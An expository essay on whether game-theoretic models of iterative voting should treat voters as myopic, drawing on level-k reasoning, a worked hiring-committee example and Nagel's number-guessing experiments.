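# Modelling voters as myopic, and the evidence on how far ahead people reason in games

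## The argument for modelling voters as myopic

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose, so anyone who applies it to voting has to say how voters think about one another. A common assumption is that voters are myopic, meaning that each responds to the current votes and ignores how the others will respond in turn. One defence of this assumption comes from experiments, in which most people playing simple games seem to reason only a step or two about what others will do.

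For example, a hiring committee of seven might use plurality rule to choose among three candidates, Ames, Burke and Cole. Each member names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Ties go to whoever comes first in the alphabet. Two members like Ames best, then Burke, then Cole. Two like Burke best, then Ames, then Cole. The other three like Cole best, then Ames, then Burke. On the first ballot everyone votes sincerely, which under plurality means voting for their favourite, and Cole leads with three votes to two each for Ames and Burke. The secretary reads out the tally and asks whether anyone wants to change their vote.

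An Ames supporter has a reason to switch to Burke. If she does, Burke and Cole have three votes each, Burke wins the tie, and she gets her second choice instead of her last. Her ballot is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome, given the other ballots. A player's best response is the action that gives the player the most, given what the player believes the others will do. Switching is the Ames supporter's best response if she believes the other six ballots will stay exactly as they are. A best response to that belief is a myopic best response. Her new ballot is a strategic vote, one she chooses for its effect on the outcome. A strategic vote can be the same as the sincere one, as it is for Cole's supporters, who do best by staying with Cole.

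She might also consider that Burke's two supporters face the same problem in reverse. If one of them moves to Ames first, Ames wins, so she could wait. But Burke's supporters can wait too, and if all four wait, Cole gets the job. A voter who takes into account how others will react to a change of vote is farsighted.

In iterative voting, voters see the current tally and may change their votes until nobody wants to. In *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting*, Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2016) compare it to polls on Doodle or Facebook, where people can log in again and change their vote, and to committees whose members sometimes ask to change theirs once they see the outcome.

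### Why equilibrium predicts little

The usual tool for predicting play in a game is Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. The committee is in equilibrium once the Ames supporter has moved and Burke wins, but it would also be in equilibrium if a Burke supporter moved instead and Ames won. A unanimous vote for Cole is an equilibrium too, even though four of the seven members rank Cole last, because Cole would still win six to one if any one of them switched. Each of the three candidates wins in some equilibrium, so Nash equilibrium alone does not predict who gets the job.

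Meir, Lev and Rosenschein (2014) point out in *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* that under plurality with three or more voters, almost any set of ballots is an equilibrium, and every candidate wins in some equilibrium, even one whom all the voters rank last. Their running example has 100 voters, of whom 45 vote for a, 40 for b and 15 for c. A supporter of c who prefers b to a gains nothing by switching to b, because a leads by five votes and would still win. No other voter can change the result alone either, so the ballots are in equilibrium whether or not the voters like the result.

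In *Empirical Analysis of Plurality Election Equilibria* (2013), Thompson, Lev and colleagues generated 1,000 elections with ten voters, five candidates and random preferences, and had a computer list the equilibria in which no voter randomises. Each election had over a million equilibria, more than one in ten of the 5^10 (about 9.8 million) possible sets of ballots. Removing weakly dominated ballots (those for which some other ballot never does worse and sometimes does better) still left over 100,000. They then gave each voter a tiny reward for voting sincerely, too small to sway a voter who could change the result. This reduced the count to 30 or fewer, with a median of three, and left 1.1 per cent of the elections with no equilibrium. Even then, only 4.4 per cent of the elections had a single possible outcome.

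Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) make the same diagnosis in *Trembling toward Duverger*: most voters in a finite election are not pivotal, so Nash equilibrium predicts little. They list the repairs that theorists have tried. Besides the small taste for sincerity, these include letting voters abstain, having each voter consider a range of tallies near the published one, and having each voter suppose that every other ballot may change with some tiny probability, which gives her own ballot a small chance of mattering.

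Another way out is to model how voters reach an equilibrium, and myopia is useful here. Suppose the committee starts from sincere ballots and members take turns making a myopic best response until nobody wants to move. This process can't reach the unanimous vote for Cole. It ends with a win for either Burke or Ames, depending on who moves first. In the 100-voter example, however, nobody has a myopic reason to move, so the process stops where it starts, as Meir and colleagues note. Still, in a small group with a close vote, the method replaces a useless prediction with a fairly precise one, provided that people do respond this way.

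### The argument and its sources

Bannikova, Dery and colleagues (2021) argue for treating voters as myopic, meaning that they do not look ahead, in *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline*, which models committees that must agree by a large majority before the rounds of voting run out. Theorists have long had formal tools for describing reasoning about other people's reasoning, but in reality, they write, most people manage only "very shallow cognitive hierarchies", or few layers of such reasoning, even in simple games. They cite two experimental papers from the 1990s, one by Stahl and Wilson and another by Nagel, whose players tried to guess a number that depended on everyone else's guesses. They add that handling beliefs about other players' behaviour together with their preferences is much harder, even for computer programs. They also cite *Beyond Equilibrium*, by Wright and Leyton-Brown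 (2010), for the claim that a large proportion of people are myopic. Since they want a model that relates easily to real behaviour, they make their voters myopic too.

Three of the deadline paper's five authors also co-wrote *Lie on the Fly* (Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2019), which contains a very similar passage. *Lie on the Fly* studies a voting centre that asks voters to compare two candidates at a time and announces, before each question, which candidates can still win. It addresses the obvious objection that a voter clever enough to manipulate the vote should also consider how the others will respond. The reply is almost word for word the same as in the deadline paper, including a footnote about jokes of the form "I know that he thinks that I know" and an episode of *Friends*. However, *Lie on the Fly* claims that people's reasoning is very shallow in "real-world scenarios",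 while the deadline paper claims that it is shallow "even in simple games". Both claims rest on the same two laboratory papers, and the narrower wording about simple games fits them better.

Neither passage is more than a paragraph long, and the reader has to supply some of the steps. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. In simple games, most people take few steps of reasoning about what others will do.
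2. Voting is no easier than those games.
3. Reasoning that shallow amounts, in voting, to responding to the votes as they stand.
4. A model whose purpose is to predict people should match how they reason.

If all four claims hold, a model of real voters should make them myopic. The experiments of the 1990s bear directly only on the claim about simple games. Bannikova and colleagues support the comparison with voting by remarking that beliefs and preferences are hard to handle together. They never state the step from shallow reasoning to responding to the tally, and their only support for it is the citation of Wright and Leyton-Brown.

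### What would test the premises

One premise of the argument is that people reason only a few steps ahead in simple games. Depth of reasoning is the number of "they will expect me to expect" steps a player takes before choosing. Experimenters can measure it with games in which each further step leads to a different choice. The premise gains support if choices cluster at the first steps across many games and many kinds of people, and loses support if depth grows with practice or with the money at stake. It is also weaker if players can reason further but choose as they do because they expect little of the others. Such players might look well ahead in a committee of colleagues they expect to reason better.

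There is a fair case that looking ahead is no easier in a vote than in a laboratory game. In a typical laboratory game, the experimenter shows the players everyone's payoffs, whereas a voter has to guess what her colleagues want before she can guess what they will do. Looking all the way ahead also takes a lot of work. If members vote in a fixed order, backward induction finds the equilibria by working out what the last voter would do after every possible sequence of earlier ballots, then what the voter before her would do, and so on back to the first. This is inefficient, and *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstention* (2026) proves that with certain restrictions on the ballots the problem is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for solving it. But this result is about how the work grows as elections get larger, and an election with seven voters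 and three candidates is much smaller than the hard cases.

There are also reasons to think voting might be the easier task. *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, 2010) observes that plurality games are extremely simple because a voter has only a few ways to vote. A published tally leaves her less to guess, and committee members often know each other's views quite well. Relevant evidence would come from laboratory elections in which different depths of reasoning lead to different ballots, ideally with the same people also playing an ordinary game.

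**Shallow reasoning means responding to the tally.** This is the least obvious of the four. Players in a guessing game choose once and simultaneously, so they have no tally to respond to. Their choices therefore cannot show directly that a shallow reasoner responds to one.

In the committee, one more step of reasoning can change a member's vote. Suppose that the secretary now accepts changes from everyone at once. An Ames supporter who reasons one step takes the other six sincere ballots as given and votes for Burke, which is the myopic best response. An Ames supporter who reasons two steps expects the others to reason one: Burke's two supporters will move to Ames, her fellow Ames supporter will move to Burke, and Cole's three will stay. Her best response is then to vote sincerely for Ames, who ties with Cole and wins. Evidence that people take "one or two steps" is therefore compatible with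 both myopic and sincere voting.

A further complication is that some people who reason shallowly take no steps at all, and so do not respond to anything. They may vote for their favourite whatever the tally, or choose at random. The models that Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted to ordinary games classify 61 and 54 per cent of players as choosing at random.

To show why a group might want to vote in rounds, Bannikova and colleagues describe two primary schools in one co-author's home town that expected 41 and 30 first-graders. A class could hold at most 42 children, and a school could split a class only above that number. The town let parents register at either school, hoping to get three small classes or at least two more equal ones, but nobody switched. A parent at the fuller school who took everyone else's registration as fixed could have swapped a class of 41 for a class of 31. Bannikova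 and colleagues attribute the parents' choice to stay to an assumption that others would move. Parents who preferred the nearer school would also have stayed, so the anecdote proves little. As told, though, it describes people who look ahead to each other's reactions, and it appears a page or two before the paper's passage on myopic voters.

Evidence from votes in which myopic and farsighted voters would cast different ballots would settle the matter. Examples include repeated polls in a laboratory and votes in committees and legislatures that decide in stages.

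**A predictive model should match how people reason.** In their 2014 paper, Meir and colleagues say that a voting theory's assumptions about what voters know and can work out should be supported by studies of human decision making, or at least not contradict them. The hardest test, in their view, is to predict how real people will vote from their real preferences. But a model with the wrong account of reasoning may still predict the right winner if few voters think further ahead or if their ballots cancel out. Finding out whether this happens requires comparing the errors of myopic and farsighted models on the same votes.

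The purpose of the model matters too. Bannikova and colleagues suggest that software could vote on people's behalf, and such a program does not have to reason as its owner does.

Another reason to model voters as myopic, independent of the experiments on depth of reasoning, is that they may not know each other's preferences. The 2010 paper by Meir and colleagues, which began the formal study of iterative voting, assumes that voters start without this knowledge and cannot coordinate. Such a voter cannot work out how the others will respond, however many steps ahead she can reason, because she does not know what they want. The assumption that voters lack this knowledge fits strangers in an online poll better than it fits a hiring committee that has argued about the candidates for a month. It also becomes less realistic as voting goes on, since a member who switches from Ames to Burke reveals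 something about her second choice.

Meir and colleagues called changing their assumption of myopia to reflect non-myopic behaviour a key challenge. Bannikova and colleagues describe their own assumption as justified only "to an extent", and they list voters who take account of each other's reasoning among the important extensions of their model.

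## What a myopic voter does and does not consider

A myopic voter treats every other ballot as fixed and works out who would win under each ballot she could cast. Her myopic best response is a ballot that elects the candidate she likes best among those possible winners. If no ballot would elect someone she prefers to the current winner, she keeps her vote as it is. She needs to know her own preferences, the current tally and the rule for ties. Her choice does not depend on what the other voters want, why they voted as they did or who will change their vote next.

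In their 2016 paper, Meir and colleagues start from the improvement step, a change in one voter's ballot that gives her a winner she prefers while all the other ballots stay the same. Her best reply is the improvement step that gives her the best winner she can get. If she votes x and the other ballots are r, the winner is f(x, r), and she looks for the x that makes f(x, r) as good as possible for her. If myopic voters stop changing their ballots, they have reached a Nash equilibrium, because nobody has an improvement step left.

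Sometimes a voter can elect the same candidate with either of two ballots. Suppose Ames has one vote and Burke has two, and ties go to whoever comes first in the alphabet. One of Burke's voters prefers Ames. She can elect Ames by switching her vote to him, but switching to Cole also works, because each candidate then has one vote and Ames wins the tie. In their 2010 paper, Meir and colleagues count only the vote for Ames as a best reply, since it is more natural to vote for the candidate one is trying to elect. The restriction matters because voters who instead vote for a candidate they aren't trying to elect can go on changing their ballots forever.

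A myopic voter also never backs a candidate to build support for them. The 2010 paper describes this as a limitation, because it can make sense to vote for someone who cannot win yet in the hope that others will do the same. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (2020) likewise suggests that real voters may care less about getting a better winner immediately than about strengthening a contender whom others could also support.

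In his survey *Iterative Voting*, Meir (2017) describes myopic voters as voting in every round "as if it is the last one". Modellers usually also assume that voters know exactly how everyone is voting now and that they always act to get a better result, but Meir lists these assumptions separately. A voter can violate either one and still be myopic. For example, some people might vote for whichever of the two poll leaders they prefer, without checking whether their vote could change the result. They are not best responding, but they are still myopic because they don't consider how others will react.

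Meir justifies the assumption that voters are myopic partly on the grounds that they don't know each other's preferences and don't move in a fixed order. Without a fixed order, a voter cannot know who might move next, which rules out backward induction even if everyone is perfectly rational.

### Levels of reasoning

Researchers who measure depth of reasoning mostly use level-k models. In these models, level-0 players do not think strategically. A level-1 player best responds to the belief that everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 player to the belief that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. In a cognitive hierarchy model, players respond to a mixture of all lower levels, so a level-2 player expects both level-0 and level-1 players.

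In *Cognitive Hierarchy and Voting Manipulation*, Elkind, Grandi and colleagues (2018) adapted the cognitive hierarchy model to voting. Their level-0 voters always vote sincerely. A level-1 voter assumes that everyone else votes sincerely and chooses the ballot that would then give her the best outcome. If she cannot improve the outcome, she votes sincerely.

Elkind and colleagues assume that level-2 voters believe every other voter is at level 0 or level 1, but do not know which. In most games, a modeller would give such a player probabilities for the others' levels and have her maximise her expected payoff. Elkind and colleagues could not do this because voting theory usually uses only rankings, which do not show how much better one candidate is than another. Instead, they count a ballot as level-2 if no other ballot weakly dominates it, given what the voter thinks the others might do.

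This definition is generous. In one of their examples, four voters each have a different favourite, and the level-2 voter's favourite wins the tie if everyone votes sincerely. A vote for her second or third choice still counts as a level-2 ballot, because some combination of moves by the others would make it the right choice. Only a vote for the candidate she ranks last doesn't count.

Elkind and colleagues chose the mixture because they think many real voters are sincere whatever the situation, whereas a level-2 voter in the level-k model believes that no such people exist. They point to Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes while 97,488 people voted for Ralph Nader, whose supporters overwhelmingly preferred Gore to Bush. The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because no single Nader supporter could have changed the result, and by the paper's definition a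 level-1 voter in that position also votes sincerely.

Elkind and colleagues stop at level 2 because it "seems plausible" that very few voters can reason further. They cite a survey by Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2013) of experiments on strategic thinking in games. The argument for myopic voters draws on the same kind of research, so the cut-off isn't separate evidence that voters stop there. Under plurality, Elkind and colleagues give a fast method for finding level-2 ballots and expect it to extend to higher levels, so computational difficulty doesn't explain the cut-off under that rule. But when each voter names four or more candidates instead of one, finding a level-2 ballot is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast general method. Finding a level-1 ballot stays easy however many candidates each voter names.

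### The hiring committee, level by level

In the seven-member hiring committee, Cole has three supporters and Ames and Burke have two each. Ames's and Burke's supporters all rank Cole last, and ties go alphabetically. Under the level-k model, everyone at a given level votes as follows:

| Level | Ames's two supporters vote for | Burke's two supporters vote for | Cole's three supporters vote for | Winner an Ames supporter expects | Winner if all seven are at this level |
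|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ames | Burke | Cole | no expectation | Cole |
| 1 | Burke | Ames | Cole | Burke | Cole |
| 2 | Ames | Burke | Cole | Ames | Cole |
| 3 | Burke | Ames | Cole | Burke | Cole |

At level 1, Ames's supporters vote for Burke and Burke's supporters vote for Ames, so Cole still wins, with three votes to two each for the others. A level-2 Ames supporter expects Burke's supporters to switch to Ames and therefore stays with Ames. But if everyone else is also at level 2, nobody switches and Cole wins again.

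Cole's supporters vote for Cole at every level, while the other voters choose their favourites at even levels and their second choices at odd levels. The ballots alone therefore cannot show whether a voter reasoned to level 2 or did not think about the matter at all. Cole wins whenever all seven voters reason to the same depth, so reasoning further can help Cole's opponents only if some of them do it and others don't.

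The 2010 paper by Meir and colleagues has a smaller example of this, with two voters who dislike a third candidate and can change their ballots at the same moment. They swap ballots every round and never settle. Repeated myopic voting in the committee also reproduces the levels if everyone revises at once, because each round's ballots are best responses to the previous round's, just as each level best responds to the level below. After five rounds the members would be casting level-5 ballots without ever having thought about anyone else's reasoning. Ballots that look like the product of deep thought may therefore come from myopic people who have had several chances to vote.

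If members change their votes one at a time, the process ends after a single change. If an Ames supporter moves to Burke, Burke wins, so Burke's supporters have no reason to move. Cole would win if the voter who switched went back, and the other Ames supporter cannot get Ames elected. Cole's supporters are all voting for Cole already. They prefer Ames to Burke, but Burke would still lead if one of them moved to Ames. If a Burke supporter moves first instead, Ames wins and the process stops for similar reasons. Myopic voters therefore reach a compromise when they take turns, but not when they move at the same time.

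The prediction that level-2 voters stay put depends on their being sure that everyone else is at level 1, but Elkind and colleagues' level-2 voter is not sure of this. For example, an Ames supporter considers the three other people who might switch: her fellow Ames supporter and Burke's two supporters. If exactly one of those three votes for Ames, she should vote for Burke, who then wins. If exactly two do, she should vote for Ames. If none or all three do, her choice makes no difference. Neither ballot dominates the other, so both count as level-2.

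Her best vote depends on how likely she thinks the others are to switch and how much she minds getting Burke. Suppose she rates Burke halfway between Ames and Cole, and thinks each of the three is independently at level 1 with the same probability. Then she should switch to Burke if that probability is below about 22 per cent and stay with Ames if it is higher. At 10 per cent, a voter who has thought carefully about the others switches to Burke, just as a myopic voter does.

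### Reasoning a few steps and not anticipating at all

A level-2 voter considers how others will respond to the situation when she chooses her ballot, so she is not myopic. Experimenters would still class her reasoning as shallow because it takes only two steps. People who "reason only one or two steps" may therefore include many who anticipate others' responses. To support the myopic model, the experiments would have to show that people typically stop after one step.

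*Gibbard–Satterthwaite Games for k-Approval Voting Rules* (Grandi, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) places all the voters of the iterative voting literature at level 1. That is right for the first change after a sincere ballot, when the tally still consists of sincere votes. Later, a myopic voter, who responds to the current tally, can act differently from a level-1 voter, who responds to sincere votes. Once one Ames supporter has moved to Burke, the other has no myopic reason to follow, because Burke is already winning. A level-1 voter who still believed that everyone else was sincere would move to Burke as well.

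In the committee, anticipating the others makes a voter look sincere, but it can also lead a voter to abandon her first choice. Elkind and colleagues describe an election with six voters in which, to use the same names, Ames, Burke and Cole have two supporters each and Ames wins ties. One of Cole's supporters has Burke as her second choice and can elect him by switching. Cole's other supporter prefers Ames to Burke. Voting myopically, she has no reason to change her vote, since Ames is already winning and she cannot get Cole elected. But if she expects the switch to Burke, she should move to Ames, who would then tie with Burke at three votes each and win. If the switch never happens, her move would not change the result. A myopic voter stays sincere here and a level-2 voter doesn't, so an experiment could distinguish them.

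Failing to anticipate can also leave voters worse off than if they had all voted sincerely. *Strategic manipulation in voting under higher-order reasoning* (Smaal, 2019), a University of Amsterdam master's thesis, gives the example of four friends choosing a holiday. Each ranks Austria, the Bahamas and China, giving two points to their first choice and one to their second. Ties go to the country that comes first alphabetically. Alice and Bob put Austria first, then the Bahamas. Carol puts the Bahamas first, then China, and Dave puts China first, then the Bahamas. If everyone votes sincerely, the Bahamas wins with five points, to four for Austria and three for China.

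Alice can do better by moving the Bahamas to the bottom of her ballot, which ties all three countries at four points and sends everyone to Austria. Bob can do the same. If they both do it, China gets five points and they end up with the country they like least. Alice should therefore change her ballot only if she expects Bob to keep his as it is. Smaal notes that this reasoning can go on without end, since Bob can reason about Alice in the same way.

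Predicting what others are doing now is different from predicting what they will do next. In a single vote, Smaal's voters predict the ballots that others are casting at the same time, which is the kind of reasoning level-k models describe. In iterative voting, they work out what further changes their own change might set off. A member of the hiring committee who holds back because someone in the other camp may move first is reasoning in this second way. Smaal proves that looking one step ahead in iterative voting does not remove the temptation to vote insincerely under positional scoring rules, which include plurality.

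Anticipation can make voters more cautious in larger elections too. *On the Theory of Strategic Voting* (Myatt, 2007) uses the example of the 1970 New York Senate race, which the conservative James Buckley won with 39 per cent of the vote while two liberals, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, took 37 and 24 per cent. In Myatt's model, each liberal voter has her own rough information about which liberal is stronger. If the other liberals switch readily on slight evidence, even a small lead in real popularity is enough for a candidate to win. The situations in which one more vote would elect Ottinger are then much like those in which it would elect Goodell, and about as likely, so a voter has little reason to give up her favourite. Myatt concludes that there is less strategic voting than there would be if each strategic voter naively expected the others to vote sincerely.

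This result depends on voters having different information. Myatt contrasts it with earlier models by Palfrey, by Myerson and Weber, and by Cox, in which everyone has the same information about the race. If all liberals know that Ottinger is ahead of Goodell, each expects the others to desert Goodell and so has more reason to desert him too. Whether a farsighted electorate would vote more or less strategically than a myopic one therefore depends on what voters know.

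### Where the counting starts

The number of steps also depends on what level-0 voters do. In most games, modellers assume that level-0 players choose at random, because a person who does not think about the others usually has no reason to prefer one action. Elkind and colleagues argue that voting is different because voting truthfully is the obvious choice. They also say that players who choose at random hardly ever appear in real games, which is hard to reconcile with the models that Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted, where most players choose at random.

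If level-0 voters cast random ballots, sincere voting becomes the level-1 ballot, and each later level also moves up by one. Weigel and colleagues show why in a step of a proof about polls. Suppose the other voters choose each candidate with equal probability, and ties are broken at random. The candidate a voter names then wins with some probability α, and each of the others wins with a smaller probability β. Voting for Ames instead of Burke changes her expected payoff by α − β times the difference between what Ames and Burke are worth to her. Because α is larger than β, her best response is to vote for the candidate she likes best.

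If the hiring committee settled ties by a draw, the same ballots would get these labels:

| What an Ames supporter does | Level, if level-0 is sincere | Level, if level-0 is random |
|---|---|---|
| Votes at random | not in the model | 0 |
| Votes for Ames | 0 | 1 |
| Votes for Burke, the myopic best response to sincere ballots | 1 | 2 |
| Votes for Ames, expecting others to switch | 2 | 3 |

Experiments on ordinary games, where level-0 is random, find that most people are at level 1. Applied to a committee, this finding predicts sincere voting if level-0 is still random, but myopic best responses if level-0 is sincere. The players in those experiments had no sincere option to start from, so anyone using them to argue for myopic voters needs a separate reason to assume a sincere level-0. Elkind and colleagues' point about honesty is a fairly good reason for a committee, where people know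 their favourite before they know anything else.

### Other things that people call myopia

The assumption that voters ignore others' reactions is older than iterative voting. Myatt writes in a footnote that in the early decision-theoretic papers on voting, from Riker and Ordeshook in 1968 to the mid-1980s, voters "do not anticipate strategic switching by others". He dates the change to the game-theoretic models of Palfrey, Myerson and Weber, and Cox, which appeared between 1989 and 1994. His list of early works includes Farquharson's *Theory of Voting* (1969), but the 2010 paper by Meir and colleagues cites the same book as an example of voters who forecast the whole game, so the history is probably less clear-cut than the footnote suggests.

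Planning only a few moves ahead is a milder limitation than ignoring others' reactions. A committee member who considers how the others will respond to her change of vote, but looks no further, still takes their reactions into account. Meir and colleagues (2014) observe that people typically fail at several steps of backward induction, citing a 2002 experiment by Johnson and others. This is a reason to doubt models in which voters reason all the way to the end of the game, but it doesn't show whether they look one move ahead, which would be enough to make an Ames supporter wait.

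Under what the 2014 paper calls **local dominance**, each voter treats the published tally as approximate. She considers every set of totals in which each candidate is within a certain number of votes of the published figure. She changes her ballot only if the change wouldn't hurt her in any of those cases and would help her in at least one. In the election with 45 votes for a, 40 for b and 15 for c, suppose a supporter of c who prefers b to a thinks each total could be wrong by three. Then a and b might really have 43 each, and her vote could elect b. Since c can't win in any case she considers, she switches to b. She still doesn't work out how anyone will respond to her switch. But because she doesn't assume the tally is exact, she can vote strategically in elections where a myopic best response would leave her ballot unchanged.

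Political scientists often call voters myopic when they **judge a government on recent events**, rewarding or punishing it for the last few months before an election and forgetting the rest of its term. This kind of myopia concerns memory and attention. Voters may think hard about how other people will vote, or not at all, whether or not they remember the whole term. Experiments on depth of reasoning therefore have no bearing on whether voters with short memories are more common than those who remember the whole term.

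## The number-guessing game and what it showed

Bannikova and colleagues write that people reason shallowly even in simple games. Part of their evidence is a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to p times the average of all the numbers wins a prize. Everyone knows p in advance. If p is 2/3 and the average is 30, the target is 20. Everyone chooses at the same time, and players who tie share the prize.

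Economists call the game a beauty contest, after a newspaper competition that John Maynard Keynes described in 1936, in which readers tried to pick the face closest to everyone's average preference. Keynes's competition corresponds to p = 1, where every step of reasoning leads to the same choice. With any other p, a further step leads to a different number. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, used this difference to measure how far people think. She had learned of the game from a lecturer who demonstrated it in class. *A Historical Note on the Beauty Contest* reports that the game's forgotten inventor, Alain Ledoux, was among more than 6,000 chess players who played an online version years later.

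### How a number reveals depth of reasoning

Suppose p is 2/3. Even if everyone chose 100, the target would be only 66.7, so 66.7 weakly dominates every higher number. A player who expects the others to see this can rule out everything above 44.4, which is two-thirds of 66.7. Repeating the argument lowers the ceiling to 29.6, then 19.8, and so on until only 0 is left.

Everyone choosing 0 is also the only Nash equilibrium. Suppose some players choose positive numbers, and let k be the highest. The average can't be more than k, so the target is below k, and whoever chose k would have had a better chance with a smaller number. The proof works for any p below 1.

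Another way to play is to guess what the others will choose and pick the best response. Someone who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of about 50 and picks 33.3. Someone who expects everyone else to pick 33.3 picks 22.2, and the next steps lead to 14.8 and 9.9. A player who takes n steps picks 50 × pⁿ. These steps are the levels of the level-k model, with random play as level 0.

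Numbers don't correspond exactly to steps of reasoning. A player's own number counts towards the average, so in a group of 15 where the others average 50, the number that exactly hits the target is about 32.6. Nagel saw no sign that anyone calculated this. A bigger problem is that the closest number wins however far it is from the target. Someone certain that the other 14 players would all choose 33 could win with any whole number from 9 to 32. She might choose 15 after two steps of reasoning, and an experimenter would credit her with three. A player who is unsure about the others has a good reason to aim at the target she expects, but the rules don't require it.

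### Nagel's first round

Nagel ran ten sessions of 15 to 18 people, using three values of p. The players sat far apart in a large classroom and played four rounds with the same group. After each round she wrote all the numbers, the average and the target on the blackboard. The winner of each round received 20 DM (about $13), and everyone received 5 DM for turning up. Players could also write down the reasons for their choices.

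| | p = 1/2 | p = 2/3 | p = 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Players | 48 | 67 | 51 |
| Number after one step | 25 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Number after two steps | 12.5 | 22.2 | 88.9 |
| Equilibrium | all choose 0 | all choose 0 | all choose 0, or all choose 100 |
| Average choice in round 1 | 27.05 | 36.73 | 60.12 |
| p times that average | 13.5 | 24.5 | 80.2 |

Nobody chose 0 in the first round of the sessions with p below 1, and only 6 per cent chose a number below 10. But the players' numbers rose with p by far more than chance would explain, so they weren't guessing at random. Few chose a number that the first step of elimination rules out. When p was 1/2, 6 per cent of players went above 50, and when p was 2/3, 10 per cent went above 67.

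Nagel classed a choice as step n if it fell in a band from 50 × pⁿ⁺¹ᐟ⁴ to 50 × pⁿ⁻¹ᐟ⁴, with both ends rounded to whole numbers. When p was below 1, the upper limit for step 0 was 50. For p = 2/3, the bands were 45–50 for step 0, 30–37 for step 1, 20–25 for step 2 and 13–16 for step 3. In the sessions with p below 1, almost half of all choices fell in the bands for steps 1 and 2, and few fell in the gap between them. In all the sessions, only 6 to 10 per cent of choices were at step 3 or beyond.

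These bands are wide. For p = 2/3 they cover 24 of the 38 whole numbers from 13 to 50, so a player choosing at random in that range would land in a band about 63 per cent of the time. Nagel therefore tested whether the bands held more choices than their share of the range would predict. They did, and the result was significant at the 1 per cent level for two values of p and at the 5 per cent level for the third.

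She also asked whether players might be starting from 100 and eliminating numbers, instead of starting from 50 and best responding. With p = 1/2 both methods give the same series (50, 25, 12.5), so those sessions can't distinguish them. With p = 2/3 the methods give different numbers, and players' choices did not cluster around the ones elimination produces. Best responding to a guess about the others therefore describes most players better.

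### Why the equilibrium choice loses

A player who chose 0 in the first round with p = 2/3 would typically have missed the target by more than 24, while a player who chose 22 would have missed it by two or three. Choosing 0 is closer to the target than choosing 22 only if the target is below 11, which requires an average below 16.5. Someone who works out the equilibrium and plays it will therefore lose unless nearly everyone else chooses a low number.

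The best number, given what the others chose, was about 13.5 for p = 1/2 and about 25 for p = 2/3, both in the band for step 2. Nearly 30 per cent of players chose from that band for p = 1/2 and about 25 per cent for p = 2/3, so many people played close to the best they could. Further steps would have made their guesses worse, so we cannot tell from their choices alone whether they were unable to reason further or saw no point in it.

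### What players did after seeing the results

Over the next three rounds the numbers fell quickly. Nagel found that players chose a lower number than they had in the previous round in 135 of 144 cases for p = 1/2 and in 163 of 201 for p = 2/3. By the fourth round more than half the choices with p = 1/2 were below 1, although only three of the 48 players chose 0. Very low choices were still risky. In one of these sessions the median fell to 0.57 in the last round, but a few high choices raised the average from 3.8 to 13, so the target was 6.5, well above what most of the group had chosen.

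To check whether players were learning to reason more deeply, Nagel measured their depth of reasoning in each round, starting from the previous round's average instead of from 50. A player at step 1 chooses p times that average, a player at step 2 chooses p² times it, and so on. The table gives the percentage of players whose choices were nearest to each step.

| Choice, measured from the last average | p = 1/2: round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | p = 2/3: round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
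|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the last average | 10.4 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| Step 0 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 14.9 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Step 1 | 27.0 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 20.9 | 16.4 | 10.4 |
| Step 2 | 31.3 | 60.4 | 29.2 | 31.3 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Step 3 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 22.9 | 11.9 | 17.9 | 25.3 |
| Higher steps | 4.2 | 4.2 | 20.8 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

Step 2 was the most common in every round. One session with p = 2/3 followed the pattern closely. Its first-round average was 37.7, so step 2 in the second round was 16.8, and the median choice was 17. The second-round average was 20.2, so step 2 in the third round was 9, which was also the median choice. Choices fell because the starting point fell, while the typical number of steps from it stayed about the same.

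Nagel concluded that the data do not support increasing depth of reasoning. That is fair for the second and third rounds, but the fourth is less clear. With p = 1/2, about 44 per cent of players were at step 3 or higher in the fourth round, up from 17 per cent in the third. The later choices also did not cluster around the exact step numbers as the first-round choices had, so the steps in this table are little more than convenient intervals.

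### The last average as a poll

These later rounds are relevant to voting because the players now had a public result to respond to. A player who expects the average to stay the same chooses p times the last average, so step 1 in these rounds corresponds to a myopic best response to a poll.

Only 10 to 16 per cent of players were at step 1 in the third and fourth rounds. The largest group was at step 2, which is the best choice if everyone else responds to the last average. If these players were anticipating the others, the experiment that Bannikova and colleagues cite as evidence of shallow reasoning is evidence against the assumption that voters are myopic.

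Nagel herself preferred an explanation without anticipation. She supposed that each player picks some fraction of the last average, then sees which fraction would have hit the target and moves towards it in the next round. In the session above, the average fell from 37.7 to 20.2 in the second round, so the target was 13.5, or 36 per cent of the first average. A player who had chosen 25, or 66 per cent of the first average, would learn that this was too high and choose a smaller fraction of 20.2 in the third round. A few such corrections would bring him to step 2 without his thinking about how anyone else reasons.

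Among players who had not just won, 73 per cent of changes went in the direction Nagel's theory predicts. Only 58 per cent were decreases in the fraction, fewer than one would expect if players were simply adding steps. The comparison favours the theory but probably overstates the support for it, because a player whose fraction was unusually high in one round would tend to choose a lower one in the next even if he picked at random.

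A falling average also differs from a poll. Everyone in the guessing game has a reason to change their guess after each round, so treating the last average as fixed is an obvious mistake. In many elections, most voters have no reason to change their ballots, and the next poll looks much like the last. Ignoring other people's reactions does less harm there, and people may be more inclined to do it. The game also resembles the hiring committee only when all the committee's members revise their votes at once.

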